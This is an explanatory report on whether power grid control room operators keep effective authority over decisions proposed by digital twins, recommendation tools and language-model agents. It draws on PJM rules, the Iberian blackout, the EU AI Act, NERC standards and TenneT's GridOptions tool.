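# Assessing human–AI interaction in power grid control rooms: do operators keep authority over automated decisions?

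## What grid operators decide, and what digital twins and AI agents do for them

A transmission system operator (TSO) is the organisation that runs a high-voltage electricity grid. Its control room operators keep the flow on every line and the voltage at every substation within limits, and they order changes when a limit might be breached. Computers have helped them for decades. Newer software recommends actions, and in laboratory prototypes, programs built on language models run the grid studies themselves and then prompt the operator to approve or reject the result. Assessing human–AI interaction in a control room means finding out whether the operators still make the decisions. The answer depends first on which decisions the job involves and how many minutes operators have to make them.

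### A shift in the control room

Operators spend much of a shift monitoring the grid. Measurements of voltage and breaker positions come in every few seconds. The Star's *Technology key to better anticipating and preventing outages* (2003) reported an interval of two to ten seconds at PJM, a TSO whose area now stretches from New Jersey to Chicago. A value outside its range sets off an alarm. In a disturbance, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide deck from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, puts the rate at 1,000 an hour.

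Operators also look for trouble that has not happened yet. A grid has N-1 security when it stays within limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Contingency analysis tests for this: a program removes one element at a time from a model of the grid and recalculates the flows. PJM's *Ops Parameters* (2020), a course for operators, teaches the arithmetic in simplified form. When a line trips, its flow moves to the other lines in proportions that depend on their impedance, the distribution factors:

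new flow = previous flow + (distribution factor × flow on the lost line)

In one of the course's examples, line B carries 500 MW, line C carries 200 MW, and B's factor for the loss of C is 0.625. If C trips, B takes on another 125 MW and carries 625 MW. Suppose B's emergency limit is 600 MW. The operator then has a problem to solve even though every line is currently within its limits.

*Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires each TSO to ensure that a "Real-time Assessment" of existing and potential conditions is performed at least once every 30 minutes. Programs supply the numbers, but ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes the assessment itself as made by people, based on what those programs show.

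The time to act depends on how far a flow has gone past which rating. A line can carry its normal rating indefinitely and its emergency rating for some hours. At its "load dump" rating it should hold for at least 15 minutes without tripping. PJM (2026) sets these default times in its operating manual:

| Situation | What the operator may use | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Actual flow above the normal rating | Everything except load shedding | 15 minutes |
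| Actual flow above the emergency rating | Everything, including load shedding | 15 minutes |
| Actual flow above the load dump rating | Everything, including load shedding | 5 minutes |
| Simulated flow after a contingency above the emergency rating | Everything except load shedding | 30 minutes |
| Simulated flow after a contingency above the load dump rating | Load shedding too, if the analysis points to a cascade | 30 minutes |

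A remedial action is a step that removes or prevents a limit violation. PJM's trainees learn to start with those that cost nothing: switching equipment in or out, or adjusting a phase angle regulator, a device that shifts power flow from one line to another. The next options are redispatch (ordering some generators up and others down) and calling equipment back from maintenance. Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, comes last. Speed matters as much as cost. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from the French TSO RTE, states that switching is quick, while starting up a power station can take hours. An operator who waits for a more certain forecast may no longer have time for the slower remedies.

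PJM teaches operators what to address first when several problems occur at once. A contingency case that the computer could not solve comes before any overload it found. The failure may mean that the voltage would collapse in that contingency or that the data is bad, and the operator has to find out which. Operators had to judge whether to trust the computer's results long before anyone proposed an AI assistant.

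Operators often give their decisions by telephone. Under the utility Snohomish PUD's *Communications* rules for switching, the system operator speaks directly to the employee at the switch, and each confirms the other's identity. Under NERC's *COM-002-4* (2017), the receiver of a spoken instruction repeats it and the issuer confirms that the repetition is correct. The US energy regulator's rule on such communication, FERC (2015), quotes NERC's definition of an Operating Instruction as a "command by operating personnel", which expressly excludes a discussion of options. On that wording, a suggestion on a screen is not an Operating Instruction until an operator turns it into a command.

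### From field measurements to a digital twin

Raw measurements do not add up to a picture of the grid. Meters drift, some readings never arrive, and two instruments on the same line disagree. A program called a state estimator therefore looks for the one set of voltages and phase angles, at every node of the network, that fits all the readings best. In the usual formulation it minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

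where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that instrument ought to show if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. A precise meter therefore pulls harder on the answer than a poor one. Once the program has x, the flow on every line follows, including lines without a working meter.

The task is large. FMLink's *New PJM state estimator provides big picture of the transmission grid* reports that an earlier PJM state estimator took in 46,837 telemetry points and modelled 45,000 nodes, and that its results were used to study 3,000 possible failures.

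The equations are non-linear, so the program starts from a guess and improves it step by step, but sometimes it never settles on an answer. *Linear State Estimator Deployment* (2022) describes the conventional estimator as giving one snapshot a minute and as known for failing to converge when the grid is critically stressed, which is when operators need it most. The paper's alternative uses fast synchronised measurements and a linear method that always returns an answer, 30 times a second. This is a real gain, but the answer can still be wrong if the measurements are wrong.

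The estimate goes into the network model in the energy management system, the control room's main software suite. PJM defines this model as a computer representation of the grid that programs use to calculate the grid's real-time state and check it against limits (reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Real-Time Reliability Model*).

A digital twin is a computer model of the grid that takes in measurements and lets people or programs simulate states and actions. It differs from an offline planning model, which is not kept up to date with the grid, and from a display of live readings, which cannot be used to test a switching action before ordering it. By this definition, a good energy management system already contains most of a digital twin, and much of the technology is older than the name. Newer projects mainly add more simulations. Kroposki justifies the twin by automation and the number of simulations,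 with a target of 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes, whereas operators now run studies by hand.

If the digital twin shows a breaker as closed when it is open, all thousand simulated scenarios will contain that error, and running more won't correct it. The operator's check will also contain the error if the operator tests a proposal on the same twin that produced it.

Control rooms sometimes lose these tools. A NERC reference document on the loss of energy management systems, revised in March 2020, analyses 521 events that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, according to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations*. NATF, a forum of North American transmission companies, used a limited industry survey to rank eleven capabilities for running the grid without such a system. Voice communication with the outside came first, and state estimation with contingency analysis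 came only eighth. Operators can carry on for a time with a telephone and their knowledge of the network. Anyone evaluating a new tool should ask whether operators can still do so after using it for some years.

### Four kinds of system

Some systems act without an operator's approval. A protection relay measures the current and voltage at a piece of equipment and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second when they indicate a fault. Automatic generation control continually adjusts the output of power stations to keep supply and demand in balance. Engineers choose the settings beforehand, and the operator learns of a relay's action afterwards, from an alarm. Relays act automatically because a short circuit destroys equipment faster than a person can read a message. Operators have never approved every action on the grid, so an assessment of their authority should focus on the decisions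 that the TSO leaves to them.

A forecast influences what operators pay attention to but leaves every action to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas TSO ERCOT, describes a tool that predicts how much charge the state's batteries will hold. It forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

A decision-support tool analyses the grid and proposes actions but does not carry them out. At the Dutch TSO TenneT, for example, GridOptions suggests switching actions to help operators deal with overloads. Ordinary contingency analysis finds overloads but leaves operators to work out the remedy.

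An AI agent chooses and uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. Kroposki shows a prototype called SEA-IT, built on a language model, that goes through the alarms after an event, runs simulations and presents yes-or-no questions to the operator, such as whether to re-run a power flow calculation or redispatch generation. The operator answers both questions by choosing between the same two letters, although a needless calculation uses some computer time and a needless redispatch changes the output of real power stations.

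### How experienced operators decide, and the case for an assistant

In 1993 the psychologist Gary Klein published a model of how experienced people decide under time pressure, based on his studies of fire commanders. In this model, which he called recognition-primed decision-making, people recognise a situation as a familiar kind, think of a workable action, and imagine carrying it out to see where it would go wrong. If it holds up, they act on it. If not, they amend it or turn to the next one. They seldom list options and compare them. Kroposki applies the model to the control room as a sequence: monitoring, alarms, a contingency, a similar case, a study or simulation, a redispatch or operating instruction, and control. Here operators test the action partly on a computer, but they recall the similar case from memory.

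The point at which software enters the sequence therefore matters. A tool that only speeds up the study tests the operator's own idea, but one that also finds the similar case and draws the conclusion takes over the steps in which an experienced person would have noticed that something did not fit.

Marot and colleagues, who made the case for an assistant at RTE, draw on a related distinction in psychology between fast intuition and slow reasoning. Novices reason through a problem and may run out of time or miss new information. Experts are quick but risk being overconfident about a case that only looks usual. Marot and colleagues compare the AI systems of 2020 to intuition, because those systems matched patterns well but reasoned poorly about causes. In their view, the assistant should strengthen the operator's intuition, and the operator should still make the final decision by reasoning.

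Their argument starts from how RTE's operators worked. When operators saw a problem, they mostly explored solutions by hand, relying on experience to know what to try, and checked the chosen one in a simulator. Learning a different part of the grid could take months. The energy transition was making flows more variable and margins tighter, and they estimated that the data needed to anticipate trouble would grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Operators could not keep up with that much data across dozens of screens, each with its own alarms. The existing tools also solved one moment at a time, so operators had to work out for themselves how a decision at eight would affect the grid at nine.

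A scenario in the paper shows why it is hard to decide whether to act or wait. At 7:00, forecasts show possible problems in two areas. In the first, an incident around 9:00 would cause overloads, and three corrective actions are available. In the second, an incident might occur around 8:30, and the only preventive action must start within a couple of minutes. By 8:00, a new simulation shows that the 9:00 problem has gone away, so waiting was the right choice in the first area. Waiting in the second area would have ruled out the only preventive action, though the forecast there might also have been wrong.

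Marot and colleagues propose a single interface organised by task instead of by alarm. Each task would show the problem, its priority, the time left and the available actions with their expected effect. Operators could reorder the tasks or create their own. Either the operators or the AI could start an exchange, but responsibility would stay with the operators.

The paper argues for a design and reports no tests of an assistant on operators, noting that no standard protocol for such a test existed. It expects assistance to hold the rise in operating costs to a few percent where it might otherwise double, but shows no calculation. It acknowledges two dangers, over-reliance (following the tool when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the tool did not report it) and the gradual loss of skill. For the loss of skill, it recommends regular training and manual problem-solving. But it also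 says operators no longer have time for manual problem-solving, so a TSO that follows this advice has to set aside hours for practice that daily work used to provide.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

In published accounts from operators and laboratories, forecasting is much further along than any other use. ERCOT uses a battery forecast and a similar one for large flexible loads. A detector for faulty market prices was still in development in August 2025; the existing rule-based check could miss some errors for more than six months. ERCOT lists real-time decision support by language models only as a potential use. It considers these models promising as supporting tools under expert oversight, but says their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. It also says that machine learning has been adopted slowly partly because its results are hard to explain.

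NERC's security standards are also an obstacle, because many commercial AI services run in the cloud and the standards restrict what a control room may send there. ERCOT thinks the definitions in those standards may need revision. According to Kroposki's slides, no cloud service is currently allowed, and the aim is a model that runs on the TSO's own premises, even on a laptop.

The larger American projects are at the research stage. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme that links its national laboratories around AI, includes a national AI platform for grid operators. In February, PNNL (2026), one of the laboratories involved, still called the platform "proposed" and said operators would test it after the model was trained. Some of the intended work is less urgent than the emergencies in PJM's table. A PNNL researcher mentions reviews of market data in which operators have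 as little as three hours to make important decisions. Brookhaven Lab leads a separate $14 million project under the same programme, whose partners include the New York system operator and several utilities. In one agent project, according to POWER Magazine, the department is developing an AI framework that helps developers find errors in their applications to connect to the grid.

None of these organisations reports a language-model agent in use in a live control room. This does not prove that there are none, since a TSO has little reason to publish its trials and ERCOT is a single case. For now, though, evidence about how operators work with agents has to come from simulators, while experience with recommendation tools can come from real shifts.

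### Formal and effective authority

Operators have formal authority over a decision when a rule or technical gate reserves it to them. Many grid rules grant this authority. NERC requires generating companies and local distributors to comply with a TSO's instructions unless that is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It also requires each TSO to give its operators the authority to approve planned outages of their own monitoring and control equipment. Software can also reserve a decision to the operator through an approval gate, which blocks an action until the operator has approved that specific action.

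Effective authority is the operator's actual ability to understand, judge, refuse, change or reverse a proposed action in the time available. Suppose the flow on a line exceeds its load dump rating, which under PJM's rules leaves five minutes to act. An AI agent proposes to open a breaker, move 150 MW of generation and shed some load, but it can't proceed until the operator clicks "approve". To check the proposal, the operator would have to confirm the readings, run the new configuration on the digital twin and look for overloads elsewhere, which would take, say, eight minutes. The operator is allowed to refuse but has no other plan ready and no time to make one, so they approve the proposal without judging it, even though the approval step worked as designed.

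If the same operator gets the same proposal for a simulated overload and has 30 minutes to correct it, they have time to check the proposal and consider an alternative. The software and the button are the same in both cases, and the log records a human approval each time.

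## Deciding which actions need the operator's approval

A TSO has to decide in advance which actions its software may take alone and which need the operator's approval, because there is no time to negotiate this while a line is overheating. It can record these decisions in a table that gives the software one of five rights for each class of action: to inform the operator, to recommend an action, to act after approval, to act unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time, or to act and report afterwards. The table sets out the operator's formal authority, but their effective authority depends largely on how many minutes they have to decide on each class of action.

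### Levels of automation and the AI4REALNET modes

The five rights match part of a scale that engineers and psychologists have used for decades. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Their scale for decisions has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does | Right in the table |
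|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | Informs, at most |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | Recommends |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Acts after approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Acts unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Acts and reports |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | None |
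| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | None |

Levels 8 to 10 don't belong in the table because an operator who doesn't know that a breaker has opened can't plan the next move. Automatic generation control is a partial exception, since a message about each of its adjustments would make everything else on the screen hard to find.

Rating a whole system's automation with a single number would be misleading, because Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Contingency analysis, for instance, automates nearly all of the analysis and none of the selection. A system that recommends an action and one that acts after approval can look identical on the screen and differ only in who carries out the action. Operators who must give the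 order themselves have to put it into words and hear it repeated back. This gives them another chance to notice a mistake, which they lose if they only click "approve".

The model's main test for any level of automation is its effect on operators' mental workload, situation awareness (perceiving the state of the grid, understanding it and anticipating what comes next), complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary tests. Software that handles every routine switching action correctly can therefore still do harm, because operators will be out of practice when it fails.

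AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, has adapted these ideas to power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include the TSOs RTE and TenneT. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe three modes of working:

- In *AI-assisted full human control*, the software gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but the operator carries out every action.
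- In *joint human-AI decision-making*, the operator and the software can each observe, decide and act. Both therefore need to know who is doing what, when and how.
- In *full AI-based control*, the operator directs a set of autonomous routines, each with a simple function, and ideally never has to intervene in one. If something fails, the system must fall back to a lower level of automation at which the operator can intervene in detail.

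Decision rights are set for each class of action rather than for a whole way of working, so a control room may use all three modes within an hour. In the joint mode, the operator and the software can overload a line by each opening another, even if each action is safe by itself. A TSO that allows this mode needs a rule that only one of them controls a given part of the grid at a time. The weak point of full AI-based control is the fallback, which returns detailed control to the operator in the middle of a fault, after a long period without practice.

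Leyli-abadi and colleagues state that no single distribution of tasks fits every case, and that designers have to reconsider it for each field and operating scenario. They place TenneT's GridOptions in the first mode only, and they think more advanced modes should wait until the tool has been shown to be reliable, robust and explainable enough. A TSO can apply the same principle to each row of its table by asking for evidence before the software moves from recommending to acting.

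Whether the operator has the right to approve actions depends on how the software is connected to the grid, not on what kind of software it is. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an agent that its developers trained to control a grid autonomously. They then built the same agent into an assistant that proposes several actions and shows their likely effects, and the operator confirms one of them for execution.

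### Writing the rows

For an imaginary TSO, part of the table might look like this.

| Class of action | Right of the software | Reason | If the operator does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an overload | Informs | Leaves every action to the operator | The warning stays on the screen |
| Running an extra study on the digital twin | Acts and reports | Uses only computer time | The study runs |
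| Switching a substation to relieve an overload forecast for the afternoon | Recommends | The operator has hours to compare alternatives | Nothing happens, and the warning returns with the next forecast |
| Redispatching up to 150 MW within 30 minutes | Acts after approval | Costs money and changes the output of real power stations | Nothing happens, and the request goes to a second operator |
| Moving a phase angle regulator by one step within an agreed range | Acts unless vetoed | Has a small effect and is easy to reverse | The software acts after two minutes |
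| Connecting a shunt reactor (a coil that lowers the voltage) above an emergency threshold | Acts and reports | Seconds count | The software acts at once |
| Shedding load to relieve an overloaded line | Recommends | Customers lose their supply | Nothing happens, and the alarm goes to a second operator |
| Shedding load when the frequency collapses | Acts and reports | Seconds count | The scheme acts at once |

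Load shedding appears twice because the same action can warrant different rights in different conditions. European practice already makes this distinction. In a 2014 draft of emergency rules, ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, listed automatic schemes for low and high frequency, manual procedures for disconnecting demand, and both a procedure and an automatic scheme for voltage. Each row should therefore include the state of the grid, an upper limit on size and a deadline, as well as the name of the action, such as "load shedding" or "redispatch". If an action fits no row, the automation should at most be allowed to recommend it, because the TSO has not considered it.

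The last column matters most when operators are busy. If the operator doesn't respond, software that needs approval waits, but software subject only to a veto goes ahead. Kroposki gives a figure of 1,000 alarms an hour during a disturbance, or one every 3.6 seconds. At that rate, an operator who doesn't object within two minutes may not have seen the message, and "acts unless vetoed" becomes "acts and reports". A TSO should therefore allow "acts unless vetoed" only for actions where it would also accept "acts and reports".

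The table must also define what one approval covers. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a directive to reduce a region's load by 20%, with an explanation of how smaller actions, such as starting local generators and rerouting surplus power, would achieve it. This layout helps operators understand a plan, but if they approve only the target and the software chooses the generators later, they approve the plan without seeing the actions that will change the grid. For consequential actions, the approval should cover the listed steps, and any change to those steps should require new approval.

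The table should say whose approval counts, because several people may be involved. Mussi and colleagues note that operating rules designate a lead operator in advance when control centres, field teams and neighbouring TSOs have to coordinate. They also argue that the functions left to people must form a psychologically sensible role. If a TSO demands approval for everything, including harmless studies, its operators will get used to clicking through requests and will do the same when a request matters.

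Many current tools need to meet only the requirements in the least demanding rows. ERCOT, for example, says machine learning in real-time operations gives operators insights and recommendations that let them make faster and better-informed decisions.

### A time budget for each row

Mussi and colleagues give every decision a "Last Time To Decide", the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline:

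last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

The operator does not have all of that time, because the control room must first detect the problem and the software must compute a proposal. What remains for judgement is:

time for judgement = deadline − detection − computation − execution

Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes. Detection takes 2 minutes, computation takes 1 and the remedial action takes 5 to carry out. The software therefore proposes four options at minute 3, and the operator must decide by minute 10. Checking all four on the digital twin, at 2 minutes each, would take 8 minutes, but the operator has only 7. The operator can check three options and ignore the fourth, or approve the one at the top of the list. If the TSO's procedure relies on operators comparing all four, their approval is only a formality.

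The same figures give very different results under the three deadlines in PJM's manual.

| Deadline | Time for judgement | Left after four checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | −3 minutes | No time to begin |
| 15 minutes | 7 minutes | 1 minute short |
| 30 minutes | 22 minutes | 14 minutes |

With a 5-minute deadline, even instant approval would come too late for an action that takes 5 minutes to carry out. The TSO needs a faster action or one that starts automatically. With a 30-minute deadline, the operator has time to check all four options, think of a fifth and call a colleague.

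Faster software helps little in the 15-minute case. The 2023 assistant produces recommendations in less than three seconds. Cutting the computation from one minute to three seconds would give the operator 7 minutes and 57 seconds, just short of the 8 minutes that four checks require. Its developers conclude that operators can use the recommendations without losing valuable time, which is true of the computation but leaves out the time needed for checking. A remedy that takes 2 minutes to switch instead of 5 would help more, giving the operator 3 extra minutes. A shorter list would also help. Even with the one-minute computation, checking three options takes 6 minutes and leaves one minute to compare them, but the software has then made part of the decision by leaving out the fourth.

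The TSO can also ask operators to decide earlier, before a fault occurs. Mussi and colleagues distinguish preventive actions, which operators plan when they can foresee a problem, from remedial actions in real time. An operator with 30 minutes to deal with a simulated overload could approve a conditional plan in which the software opens a particular breaker if line C trips. This lets the operator make the judgement without the pressure of the actual fault. However, the approval depends on the forecast being accurate. If two other lines have gone out of service in the meantime, the operator has approved the action for a different grid configuration, so a conditional approval needs an expiry time and a list of the conditions under which it lapses.

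A time budget based on averages overstates how long operators have to judge. They need that time in the difficult cases, when they take longest to detect the problem and may have to handle two problems in the same seven minutes. The TSO should use times from slow simulator runs and include the time spent on telephone calls.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E set up a 49-member panel to investigate, led by two experts from unaffected transmission system operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was Europe's most severe blackout in more than two decades, and the panel traced it to a combination of many factors. The voltage rose too high and generators disconnected in a cascade, which had not happened in any previous blackout in continental Europe.

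ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the times of the last phase:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
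| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The separation from France and Morocco came 24 seconds after the first of these losses. Nineteen of those seconds passed between the Granada and Badajoz losses, and the rest of the sequence took five. The direct-current links to France tripped at 12:33:23, which extends the sequence to 26 seconds, according to the trade publication Enlit, citing the panel's earlier factual report. The three losses add up to 2,010 MW. About five weeks after the event, EPRI (2025), a research institute of the electricity industry, relayed a slightly higher preliminary count of 2.2 GW in 20 seconds.

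Shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, the power that swings between the grid and its equipment without doing work. In Spain, operators connect and disconnect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found that the TSO could not connect the rest in time because manual switching needed processing time. According to POWER Magazine, operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when oscillations on the grid had pushed the voltage down. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also lists the lack of time for manual activation among three reasons why voltage control failed. The expert's other two reasons were that conventional generators did not control voltage as required and that renewable plants did not control it at all.

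No approval step could have worked in that last phase. Even if a tool had had a perfect proposal ready at 12:32:57, an operator would have had only 19 seconds to read it, judge it and act before the second loss. The operators' decisions mattered earlier, in the two hours after significant voltage swings began around 10:30. The measures that the French and Spanish TSOs took against the oscillations worked but also raised the voltage, which stayed within its operating range. An assistant might have been useful during those two hours, for instance by showing how close the voltage was to its upper limit after the oscillations stopped, but nobody has tested this.

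Automatic switching would not necessarily have saved the grid. Automatic load shedding acted quickly enough in both countries but failed to stop the collapse. ENTSO-E attributes this failure to the event being an overvoltage, whereas the scheme was designed to correct a shortage of generation. Shedding load also reduces the flow on the lines, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

EPRI found that the lack of automatic switching for devices such as shunt reactors reduced the Spanish grid's ability to respond quickly to voltage changes. The final report is more cautious about the remedy. According to Enlit, it recommends that TSOs analyse approaches to automatic activation in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The case supports giving a shunt reactor two rows in a table of decision rights. In the first, the voltage is normal and the operator decides whether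 to connect the reactor. In the second, the voltage is above a threshold and the reactor connects automatically, with the operator informed afterwards, so the important human decision becomes choosing and testing that threshold.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not require a person to approve every action. Annex III counts AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system.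 Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, level of autonomy and context of use.

An automatic action may therefore comply if an operator can interrupt or reverse it. Requiring a person to approve each action may not be enough to comply if that person has no time to judge it. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of two TSOs, say it is an open question how far such oversight is feasible.

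Whether the Act covers a particular grid tool is less clear. Its recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the safety of people and property. An AI agent that opens breakers to prevent damage would probably qualify, but a battery forecast probably would not. Article 6 also exempts some systems that only prepare a person's assessment. TSOs have more time to find out which tools are covered because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. For Annex III systems, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

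European grid law already contains a model for the right to recommend. Under the EU's guideline on system operation, regional coordinators give recommendations, and each transmission system operator (TSO) decides whether to follow them. The TSO remains responsible for the security of its own area, according to the Spanish text in the official gazette, BOE. This rule protects the TSO's authority as an organisation but leaves open whether the person on shift can refuse a recommendation. *Recommendation No 01/2025* (2025), from ACER, the EU's agency of energy regulators, repeats the aim that TSO employees in real-time operation hold a certificate to run the grid securely in all situations.

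In North America, NERC's standards do not forbid all autonomous control by AI, though people often claim they do. TOP-001 requires a TSO to maintain reliability through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions, which NERC defines as commands by operating personnel. PER-003 requires a TSO to staff its real-time positions with operators who hold a NERC certificate. Together, these rules prevent a TSO from replacing its certified operators with an AI agent, but they do not require an operator to approve every action on the grid. Other standards cover actions taken automatically: PRC-006 governs programmes for automatic load shedding at low frequency, and PRC-012 governs automatic schemes that detect predetermined conditions and take corrective action.

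PRC-012 calls for a review of a new or functionally changed scheme before it goes into service, and an AI agent would probably have difficulty with that review. Engineers can examine fixed logic, such as "if these two lines trip, disconnect that generator". A language-model agent may choose a different action each time, so reviewers would have no such logic to approve. The standard was not written with such agents in mind, and their status under it seems unsettled.

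In its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC favours giving operators the final input. The white paper is guidance, so NERC cannot penalise a TSO for departing from it. The common claim may come from mistaking this advice for a standard.

### Should a person always have the last word?

The case for always leaving the final decision to the operator rests on knowledge and accountability. Operators know things that no model contains, such as a crew still at work in a substation or a breaker that stuck last winter. They can also answer for a decision afterwards, and the developers of the 2023 assistant left the final decision to the operator for this reason. Mussi and colleagues' assessment of their use cases also called for final decisions to remain under human supervision. The weakness of this position is that it includes decisions the operator has no time to check.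 An operator who has seven minutes for eight minutes of checking is logged as making the final decision without having finished the checks, and in the last 24 seconds before the Iberian grid collapsed, operators had no time to decide anything.

Others hold that some decisions must be made too quickly for an operator to approve them. Protection relays have long handled short circuits automatically, and the same argument is made for voltage, as with the Spanish reactors. But the cascade also consisted largely of automatic actions. Generators disconnected one after another because their protection reacted to high voltage, and ENTSO-E found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A fast response helps only if someone has chosen the right one beforehand. The argument is also limited to decisions needed within seconds. A supplier who uses it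 for a 15-minute overload should have to show that neither a shorter list nor a faster remedy would give the operator enough time.

Another objection is that mandatory oversight can leave people with the blame but without control. Ben Green examines 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement can make a faulty system look acceptable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility falls on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. She compares this person, whose blame protects the technology, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

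In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, a control room lamp indicated that a relief valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was still open. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators. An approval log could also lead to grid operators being blamed, because it records the operator's name and the time of approval but not that the operator needed another minute to check the options.

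A defender of oversight can answer that grid operators differ from many of the officials in the policies Green discusses. Operators hold certificates, train for emergencies and can check an algorithm's output against the grid's own measurements. They may well be better at catching errors, and a TSO can test whether they are. Green similarly asks that an institution first justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. The objection therefore counts against untested approval steps, but gives no reason to remove operators from decisions they can make well.

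For the overload with seven minutes left, the TSO could shorten the list to three options or find a remedy that takes less than five minutes. If neither works, it could make the action automatic and record the engineers and managers who approved the trigger as responsible for it. Leaving the row as "acts after approval" would take the least effort, but it would record the operator as responsible for a decision they had no time to make.

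## How operators have worked with AI tools that recommend grid actions

How much choice a recommendation leaves operators depends on what they look at, in what order, and what they skip. Researchers have studied this at the Dutch TSO TenneT, where senior operators use the GridOptions tool to prepare for overloads up to a day ahead and rated it highly. In an older study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an engineer tried a recommender in a simulated control room in 2022 and often ignored it.

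### What GridOptions offers

GridOptions deals with congestion, which occurs when more power would flow through a line than it can safely carry. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version in *GridOptions Tool*. This version covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where cheap land has attracted solar parks and operators face unfamiliar flows.

The only remedial action the tool proposes is reconfiguring a substation. The lines entering a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two nodes, so power takes different routes through the network. This costs far less than redispatch, but nine substations with several configurations each allow more combinations than a person can examine.

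The software searches them in stages. It calculates the flows for every permitted combination at every time step of the next day, with the grid intact and after each single outage. It keeps the combinations that stay within limits for longest and scores each possible move from one to the next:

cost = w₁ × loading with the grid intact + w₂ × loading after an outage + w₃ × times of switching + w₄ × open couplers + w₅ × amount of switching

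For any set of weights w, the program finds the best strategy for the day, meaning a grid configuration for every time step. Nobody can say how much extra switching a given drop in loading is worth, so the program repeats the search with many random weights. It then groups similar results and keeps 20 to 30 strategies that differ in their merits and in the substations they use.

Viebahn and colleagues warn that a new set of strategies every day could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before applying it. For this reason, and because the full calculation was too slow, the first deployment used a fixed shortlist. Each day the software tested the same strategies against the new forecast. The developers planned to revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. Operators could therefore do much of their judging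 in advance, without time pressure, and in the evening they only had to decide whether a familiar strategy suited the next day. However, an unusual day may need a strategy that is not on the list.

Viebahn and colleagues found that simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. This early result comes from calculations, and they left a systematic analysis of many congested days to a later article.

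Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, use four objectives, including the worst line loading after an outage and the number of switching actions. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators possible configurations, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into constraints for the software.

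An assessor should ask to see such answers, because they record operators' refusals and the reasons for them. They also make later refusal rates harder to interpret. Once software filters out everything operators used to refuse, they will refuse less often, and a low refusal rate could mean either that the proposals are good or that the operators have stopped judging them.

### Mapping the operator's steps

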